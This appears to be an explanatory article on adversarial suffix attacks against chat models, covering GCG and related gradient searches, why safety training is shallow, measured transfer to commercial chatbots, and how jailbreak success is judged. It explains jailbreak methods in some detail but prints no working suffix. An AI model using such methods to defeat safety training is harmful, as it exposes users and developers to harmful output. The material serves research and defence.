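# Adversarial perturbations in language models and why they transfer

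## What an adversarial perturbation is in a language model

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, meant to get an output the model should not produce. In a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is text. Much of the research concerns the adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker appends to a request. The suffix can make the model comply with a request it would otherwise decline, which researchers call a jailbreak. They find such suffixes by automated search, most often with a 2023 method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Some suffixes also work on requests, and even on models, that were not used in the search, which is called transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes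 in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) describe transfer as well established but surprising, since it occurs between models with different architectures and training data. They note that the field lacks a rigorous account of when and why it happens.

### From images to text

Adversarial perturbations first drew attention in image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues adjusted the pixel values of test images to maximise a neural network's prediction error, keeping the changes too small for a person to see. They could change the network's answer almost at will. They called the altered images adversarial examples and found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another.

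*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the definition that grew out of this work. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a classifier with trained parameters $\hat\theta$, $x$ an input and $\tilde{x}$ the altered input. Then $\tilde{x}$ is an adversarial example if

$$\mathcal{F}(x;\hat\theta) \neq \mathcal{F}(\tilde{x};\hat\theta) \quad \text{while} \quad \mathcal{G}(x,\tilde{x}) \leq \epsilon,$$

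where $\mathcal{G}$ is a distance that stands in for human perception and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. The distance limit does most of the work here. Anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and nobody would call that an attack. Keeping the change imperceptible guarantees that the right answer has stayed the same. For images a norm (a standard measure of the overall size of the pixel changes) is a good proxy for what people notice, according to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

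Text has no equally good proxy. A pixel can become a thousandth brighter, but a word cannot be changed by such a small amount. Changing even one word can change what a sentence means, and *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that this defeats the purpose, because the correct answer is supposed to stay the same while the model's answer changes. Researchers have counted altered words, computed edit distances and tried to score the change in meaning. None of these measures became standard, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) lists imperceptibility in text as an open issue. Human judgements do not consistently match the size of the change either. In the experiments of *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers found texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of alterations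 made no difference to whether readers detected the altered words. Readers also reported fewer grammatical errors in the more heavily altered texts, although an automatic checker counted more.

An adversarial suffix avoids this difficulty. It is a large change by any of these measures, and a person reading the prompt would notice it at once. But it leaves the request intact word for word, and the same person would agree that the proper response has not changed. Keeping perturbations small was meant to ensure this. Suffixes do introduce a different complication, because a chat model has many acceptable responses, whereas a classifier has one correct label per image, and somebody has to judge whether a given response is acceptable.

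### One prompt through a chat model

Suppose a user sends a chat model a request that its developers do not want it to fulfil, and adds a suffix to the end. Software wraps the message in a chat template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), the model receives the instruction, then the suffix, then the closing template tokens, and its answer starts right after those.

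Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe the computation that follows. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the two models they studied, GPT-2 and GPT-J. An embedding matrix supplies a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, and every layer adds two updates to each of them:

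$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Researchers call such a vector an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only component that moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, and the weights sum to one. The head then transforms the vectors at those positions, multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

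After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The decoding software uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the computation for the next token.

In this architecture, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the tokens of the request before it. It can only affect what the model computes at the suffix's own positions, at the template tokens that follow and in the answer. The closing template tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference between their activations for a dangerous request and for a harmless one must have come from earlier positions through attention. This is why many jailbreak studies read activations at these tokens.

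Researchers often describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space, so that the projection $\phi^{\top}x$ of an activation $x$ measures how strongly the property is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Single neurons are a worse unit of analysis than directions because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading hypothesis attributes this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

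### How safety training produces refusals

A model that has only learned to predict text will often go along with a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured harmful output from the base version of Llama-2-7B on 68.6% of 330 harmful test instructions, and from the safety-trained version on none. Training closes that gap in stages. In the supervised stage, developers collect pairs of a harmful query $q$ and a safe response $r$, and adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the response more probable, token by token. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) writes the quantity to minimise as

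$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,r)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{\theta}(r_i \mid q, r_{<i}).$$

Developers then usually train the model on preferences, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely.

The refusals this process produces are formulaic. On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model of similar size used a single phrase in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then forced the Llama base model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a phrase of this kind. Its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore prevent much of the harmful output by changing only the first few tokens, and a comparison of the base and trained models showed that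 their predictions differed most at those positions. Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People who write training examples do not naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what would follow one. An attacker who can change the opening therefore has a good chance of changing the rest of the answer.

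The Llama-2 and Gemma figures predate safe-completion training, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, and may not hold for models trained this way. The earlier method taught the model to classify the request and then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training also allows a partial answer that stays at a harmless level of detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives its reward as $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ and $s$ score the helpfulness and safety of the model's response from 0 to 1.

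### Measuring success and transfer

The basic measurement is the attack success rate. Ball and colleagues define it for a suffix $s$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(s) = \frac{n^{s}_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n^{s}_{\text{total}}},$$

the share of tested prompts on which appending $s$ leads to a jailbroken response. Somebody, or something, must decide what counts as jailbroken. Ball and colleagues gave that job to another language model, whose verdicts agreed with human ones 98.65% of the time in a check. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a trained classifier that grades responses from 0 to 1, and counted grades of 0.65 and above as successes, grades of 0.35 and below as failures and the rest as borderline. Identical responses could yield different rates under the two schemes. The choice of prompts matters as well: if the model already answers some of them without any suffix, those inflate the rate, and for this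 reason Ball and colleagues leave such prompts out when they plot transfer.

A suffix transfers across prompts when an attacker finds it on one prompt and it also works on others given to the same model. This is also called universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure it as the suffix's success rate on all 741 of their harmful instructions, so a suffix that succeeds on 74 of them has a universality of about 10%.

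Transfer across models means that a suffix found on one model works on another. Ball and colleagues count this as transfer whether the prompt on the second model is the original one or a new one. A new prompt is the more demanding case, because the suffix must then work despite a change in both prompt and model.

How much transfer matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access, meaning they have its weights and can compute its activations and gradients. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually have black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) attacked image classifiers with only black-box access in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. If a suffix transfers across models, an attacker can search for it on an open model and use it on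 a closed one.

### Tools for studying the inside of a model

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. One might record the activations at the last template token for several hundred harmful and several hundred harmless requests, then train the probe to tell the groups apart. If it succeeds on new requests, the activations at that position contain information that separates the groups. The model may not use that information, however, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names as a main limitation of the method. A more serious problem is that a probe can score above chance even when the representation doesn't contain the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows this in an experiment where the concept was absent. The probe scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept was uncorrelated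 with the feature the model needed for its main task, but its accuracy rose as the correlation in the data grew. A probe for harmful requests could similarly detect length instead of harm if the harmful examples happened to be longer than the harmless ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about cause.

Sparse autoencoders also read activations without changing them, but they need no labels. An encoder network turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from the list. Training minimises

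$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises lists with too much in them. Ideally each entry of $z$ then tracks one feature. An entry might, for instance, be active only in passages about fireworks, and a researcher would label it by reading those passages. Such a label records a correlation. To test cause, the researcher has to raise or suppress the entry and see whether the output changes accordingly, and Barez and colleagues report that some features pass this test. They also warn that the method can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not prove that hypothesis.

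Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a model's prediction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing some of the activations, such as one layer's MLP output, with the saved ones. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the replaced activations carried information about the landmark. Language and sentence form cannot explain the shift, because they are the same in both prompts.

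Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, and the direction of copying determines what the experiment can establish. Suppose a clean prompt produces some behaviour and a corrupted prompt does not. If copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, that activation was sufficient to restore it. If copying from the corrupted run into the clean run destroys the behaviour, the clean activation was necessary. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. When the behaviour needs both component A and component B, damaging A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. When either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but damaging A alone does not break it. Real models contain backup components that partly take over when a researcher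 disables the usual one, so an important component can look unimportant when damaged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (removing the component), new prompts, and controls that patch unrelated states.

Attention knockout blocks the direct flow of information between two positions by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. The researcher then measures how the output changes. Geva and colleagues used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject tokens ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. This is causal evidence that information travels directly between those positions at those layers. It does not rule out other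 routes, since they blocked only a few neighbouring layers at a time and information may have crossed earlier or passed through a token in between.

Steering changes a model's activations along a chosen direction. The most important example for jailbreaks is the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but not that it is the model's only representation of refusal. Barez and colleagues use this example to argue that a concept like refusal may be spread over several layers and components, with a single steerable direction capturing only part of it.

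## How a search finds input changes that alter the output

Misspellings, extra spaces and differences in phrasing often affect whether a chatbot answers a question correctly, even though they shouldn't. An attacker's search exploits this sensitivity more efficiently by using the model's gradients to work out which changes will affect the output most.

### Changes that nobody optimised

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how much accuracy fell. It used only changes that preserved the correct answer and the information needed to find it. A language model checked samples of every type of change, human annotators checked the riskiest types, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for four of the eight models. Each figure is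 the average loss across the six benchmarks, using the most damaging variant of the change on each.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

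The larger Llama model handled extra characters much better than the smaller one, but typos only slightly better. The figures come from the worst variant each time, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary typo. In a separate test with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 2.79 points, or by 2.38 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

Formatting can matter more than spelling. Test prompts often include a few solved examples separated by some character. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.59% with an at sign and 32.97% with a question mark, though its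 average of 69.3% across separators suggests that the question mark was unusually bad.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B the same science questions in 12 prompt templates. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, but only 0.005 when another language model judged its written responses. Human graders largely agreed with that judge. But when they graded a sample of answers from six benchmarks, their verdict was the same across all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while the model gets different questions right from one template to another.

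Reordering the answer options has a similar effect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses roughly cancelled, so accuracy barely changed. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and reordered only the options that the model had given almost no probability when it judged each one separately. This still changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. The plausible options kept their letters and positions, so a preference for particular letters cannot explain the result.

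### Many small changes that add up

Random typos push a model's output in no consistent direction. An attacker can choose changes that all push it the same way, and in a model with many inputs this makes an enormous difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the argument with a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the input and $\eta$ the perturbation, then

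$$w^{\top}(x+\eta) = w^{\top}x + w^{\top}\eta.$$

Suppose that no single input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker increases the output most by raising each input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering each input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, which gives $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term of $w^{\top}\eta$ is then positive. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$.

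For example, let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and let every weight have magnitude 0.1. Changing one pixel moves the output by 0.001. Changing all 784 pixels of a small greyscale image moves it by 0.784, and changing the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 photograph moves it by about 150. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical total would be $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.028 for the small image and 0.39 for the photograph.

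Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. In place of the weights, the attack uses the gradient of the loss $J$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient measures how quickly the loss rises as each input changes, and the perturbation is

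$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after the perturbation, and a deeper network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. The changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, since networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of the perturbed images. Training on images perturbed with the gradient brought the error down to 17.9%.

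The same argument may explain why perturbations transfer between models. If a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact image, and models trained on the same task learn similar weights, one direction should raise the loss in several models. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took images perturbed to fool a deeper network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds to inputs near particular points and behaves much less linearly, the corresponding figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer in this setting, though not the only one.

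Later measurements suggest that linearity near the original image doesn't fully explain the attack. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the perturbed image usually lies in a different region from the original, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The gradient can still be a useful guide, because crossing a boundary changes the slope without necessarily reversing it. But the slope at the starting point predicts the output less reliably as distance grows. This matters more for text, where even the smallest possible change can move an embedding a long way.

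### Choosing which word to replace

Text can be changed only by swapping whole tokens, and *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to use a gradient to choose the swaps. The method represents a swap as a change from one vector to another and uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change. In one example, replacing a single letter in the word "mood" moved a news classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

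Consider a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and suppose a researcher wants to find a one-word swap that makes it misread a positive review. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current word, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a candidate and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. The estimated change in the loss, in the form that Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, is

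$$\Delta J \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot g.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the old embedding be $(1, 0)$ and the gradient $(-0.4, 0.6)$. For a candidate at $(0, 1)$, the estimate is

$$(-1, 1)\cdot(-0.4, 0.6) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.$$

For a candidate at $(0.5, 0.5)$, it is

$$(-0.5, 0.5)\cdot(-0.4, 0.6) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.$$

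The first candidate looks twice as good. These estimates take little compute. Testing every replacement exactly for ten words, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would take about 500,000 runs of the model. Computing the gradients for all ten positions takes one forward and one backward pass, and each estimate after that is a single dot product.

The estimates can be wrong because they assume that the loss has a constant slope. The second candidate lies halfway between the old embedding and the first candidate, so its estimated change is half as large. Suppose that the loss curves downwards and the true change is the estimate minus 0.4 times the squared distance from the old embedding. The squared distances are 2 and 0.5, which makes the true changes $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. The second candidate is therefore better. The gradient alone doesn't show this curvature, so the search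 uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, runs the model on each shortlisted swap and keeps the one with the best actual loss. It then has to recompute the gradient, because replacing one word can change the effect of replacing another.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier by swapping words. To preserve each sentence's meaning, they allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they didn't replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they could fool the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A search for an adversarial suffix doesn't need these restrictions because it leaves the request unchanged.

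Researchers have also used this kind of search to make models perform better. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for tokens that would help BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words, to judge film reviews. They added the same tokens to the prompt for every review. RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the test sentences correctly with a prompt the researchers wrote themselves and 91.4% with the tokens found by the search, even though the best prompt was the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%.

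### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this search to chat models. They needed a goal that a computer could score, so they searched for a suffix that made the model open with a sentence agreeing to the request and repeating it. They chose this over a particular harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would probably be useless for other requests. Once a model has begun this way, it will often go on to answer. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response helps explain why.

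If $x$ is the full prompt including the suffix, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ are the tokens of the desired opening, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}).$$

The loss falls as the target opening becomes more probable, so the search looks for swaps that lower it. The opening repeats the request because, if the target were only a word such as "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix containing an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless.

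GCG starts with a placeholder suffix and changes one token at a time. At each step, it computes the gradient at every position in the suffix and uses it to list the tokens that look most likely to lower the loss there. It randomly samples single-token swaps from these lists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the actual loss, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss for the next step. To find one suffix for many requests or several models, the search adds up their losses and looks for swaps that lower the total. The next section covers whether such a suffix also works on models outside the search.

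Almost every part of GCG existed before. The main difference from AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG compares candidates across all positions and can make the change wherever it helps most. This mattered a great deal when Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Vicuna, an open chat model, output specific harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%. In a second test, where the model only had to go along with a harmful instruction, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 instructions.

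Other models have proved much harder to attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran GCG directly on Llama2-13B-Chat, a model trained for safety using human preferences. The three suffixes they found raised its rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points. Attacks can also fail after reaching the target opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues recorded some in which the model began by agreeing and then refused.

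GCG suffixes look like nonsense because nothing in the loss rewards readable text. The search scores a token only by its effect on the probability of the opening, and it can choose from a vocabulary full of word fragments and punctuation. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so a search that ignores readability will rarely end on one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also attributes the nonsense to updating tokens separately, because a swap gets no credit for making a phrase grammatical if that requires a second swap.

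AutoPrompt produced the nonsense while improving a sentiment classifier, so harmful intent does not explain it. The nonsense may fit the search data slightly better than ordinary language. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022) compared AutoPrompt with a method that produces readable prompts, also on sentiment tasks. AutoPrompt often reached a slightly lower loss on the training examples, but its prompts did worse on new ones. This suggests that some of what an unrestricted search finds is specific to the examples it used, although the comparison did not involve jailbreaks.

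### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

An attacker with white-box access can add a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the embeddings instead of changing tokens, and adjust it by gradient descent. This search is much easier than a search over tokens because every coordinate can move by any amount in either direction. The attacker can take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, rather than relying on a single gradient to predict the effect of a large change.

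But the resulting embedding usually does not correspond to any text. In the two-dimensional example, moving the old embedding $(1, 0)$ by 0.4 times the gradient takes it to $(0.84, 0.24)$. The loss should rise by about 0.2, but no word has this embedding, and rounding it to the nearest word gives back the original word and loses the gain. Zou and colleagues tested two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, that use continuous optimisation to search for text. Neither made Vicuna output any of the harmful strings exactly, while GCG succeeded on 88% of them. Wallace and colleagues also tried a continuous method, projected gradient descent, when searching for their triggers, and found that the linear estimate converged faster.

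This kind of perturbation cannot be used against a closed model that accepts only text, but it can still test a model's robustness. Every token swap is also a change of embedding, so a model that withstood all embedding changes up to a certain size would withstand all token swaps within that size. A model that withstands those token swaps may still fail on vectors that no text can produce.

Training a model to resist embedding perturbations may therefore give limited protection against changes to actual text. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training on perturbed embeddings with training on real character swaps, using their character-level news classifier. Their attack fooled the ordinary classifier 98.16% of the time, the one trained on perturbed embeddings 87.43% of the time, and the one trained on character swaps 69.32% of the time. The comparison favours training on character swaps because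 those swaps came from a weaker version of the attack used in the test.

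## How often perturbations transfer

Published transfer rates for adversarial suffixes range from zero to nearly 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, and some comes from how researchers choose requests and count successes.

### The 2023 results on commercial chatbots

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They ran two searches on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests, so each success involved both a new request and a new model. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

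| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

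The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. The paper reports these headline figures inconsistently, with 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in the text but "up to 84%" for the two models in the introduction.

Rates varied widely with the choice of suffix. Claude 1 complied with 2.6% of requests under one suffix and 37.6% under another, while GPT-4 was slightly more resistant to the second than to the first. Claude 2 complied with only 2.1%, or about eight of 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

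The suffix also succeeded close to 100% of the time on several of the open models tested that had played no part in the search. On Pythia-12B, however, asking the model to start with "Sure here's" worked equally well, so that result is little evidence that the suffix itself was effective.

Transfer across prompts was strong even on a model with safety training. A suffix that Zou and colleagues found on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and on 84% of 100 new ones. Transfer across models was less predictable. During the search on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, the success rate on commercial models rose at first, then fell while the loss on the source models was still slowly decreasing. The suffix seems to have overfit to peculiarities of the source models late in the search.

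### Open models with stronger safety training

Meade and colleagues repeated the searches on the same groups of source models and tested the suffixes on a wider range of targets. Their figures here come from the paper's first version, of April 2024; it has since changed its title. They used 13 open models, six of which (from the Llama2, Gemma and Starling families) had gone through preference training for safety. For each group of source models they ran three separate searches and reported the average result. They measured the gain from adding a suffix,

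$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big),$$

and used Llama-Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the responses.

The test was easier than the original in one respect, because it used a new model but the same 25 requests as the search. Even so, the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B-Chat, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Suffixes from two of the three source groups transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat, and suffixes from the Vicuna models transferred to Guanaco-7B. Neither target had gone through preference training for safety. OpenChat-3.5-7B hadn't either, but it resisted the suffixes.

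These zeros don't rule out a small success rate. Llama2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to requests of this kind without a suffix, so a gain of zero across three suffixes and 25 requests means that all 75 answers were harmless. If the true success rate were 2%, about the level reported for Claude 2, 75 failures in a row would still occur about 22% of the time, assuming independent trials. The result rules out a rate anywhere near the GPT-3.5 figures, but it doesn't show whether the model is completely immune or only very resistant.

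Meade and colleagues also searched directly on the preference-trained models, and those suffixes did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2. This is weaker evidence about transfer than the searches on Vicuna provide, since GCG works well on Vicuna. Two of the three suffixes from a joint search on both Llama2 models drew no harmful responses from those same models, so there was no effect to transfer.

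Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama2-7B base model on conversations with responses written by Llama2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, this copy gave harmful responses to 0.2% of requests on average across five benchmarks, compared with none for the original. But GCG achieved a high success rate on the copy within the first few steps of the search, while attacking the original was much slower and harder. A model's refusal rate on requests without a suffix is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond when one is added. The comparison suggests that preference training adds some robustness that imitation doesn't pass on, although the two models also differed in how much safety data they saw.

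Transfer followed the same pattern. For each target, Meade and colleagues picked the most successful of 21 groups of source models, leaving out the target itself. Even then, almost no perturbations transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, but many transferred to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, which had learned to refuse from example responses alone.

Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also had it, and Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to that model. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also repeated part of the 2023 experiment on four open models, with the original requests and success test, and got similar rates. The 2023 measurements therefore hold up in that setting, and the dispute is over how far they generalise. Ball and colleagues are right that transfer is well established in the sense that several groups have observed it, but that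 doesn't mean a given suffix will probably work on a given model.

Suffixes transferred better across prompts. Those from models without preference training worked on requests from other benchmarks, including requests for hate speech, a category absent from the search. For the four such models that Meade and colleagues examined most closely, the gain was higher on 25 new requests from the original collection than on the 25 used in the search. It was noticeably lower on the Q-Harm benchmark. The benchmark itself may account for part of that drop, since one of the examples printed in the paper is a question about which country the Dutch inhabit, and a suffix is unlikely to produce a harmful answer to that.

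### Deciding what counts as a success

Zou and colleagues wrote that they counted a response as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what was asked, and that deciding this could take human judgement. Meade and colleagues describe the test differently, as a search for strings that usually indicate a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The attack counts as a success if none of these strings appears.

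This test makes errors in both directions. It counts a rambling answer with no usable content as a success because the answer contains no refusal. It counts a detailed harmful answer as a failure if the answer mentions that something is "illegal", because the list includes that word, along with "Hello!".

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such tests depart from human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 responses, drawn from four models and 17 jailbreak methods, for how fully the model had been jailbroken. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and scored the same responses with automated judges. In the table, the average error is the judge's score minus the human score, and the rank correlation shows how closely the judge's ranking of the methods on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking.

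| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

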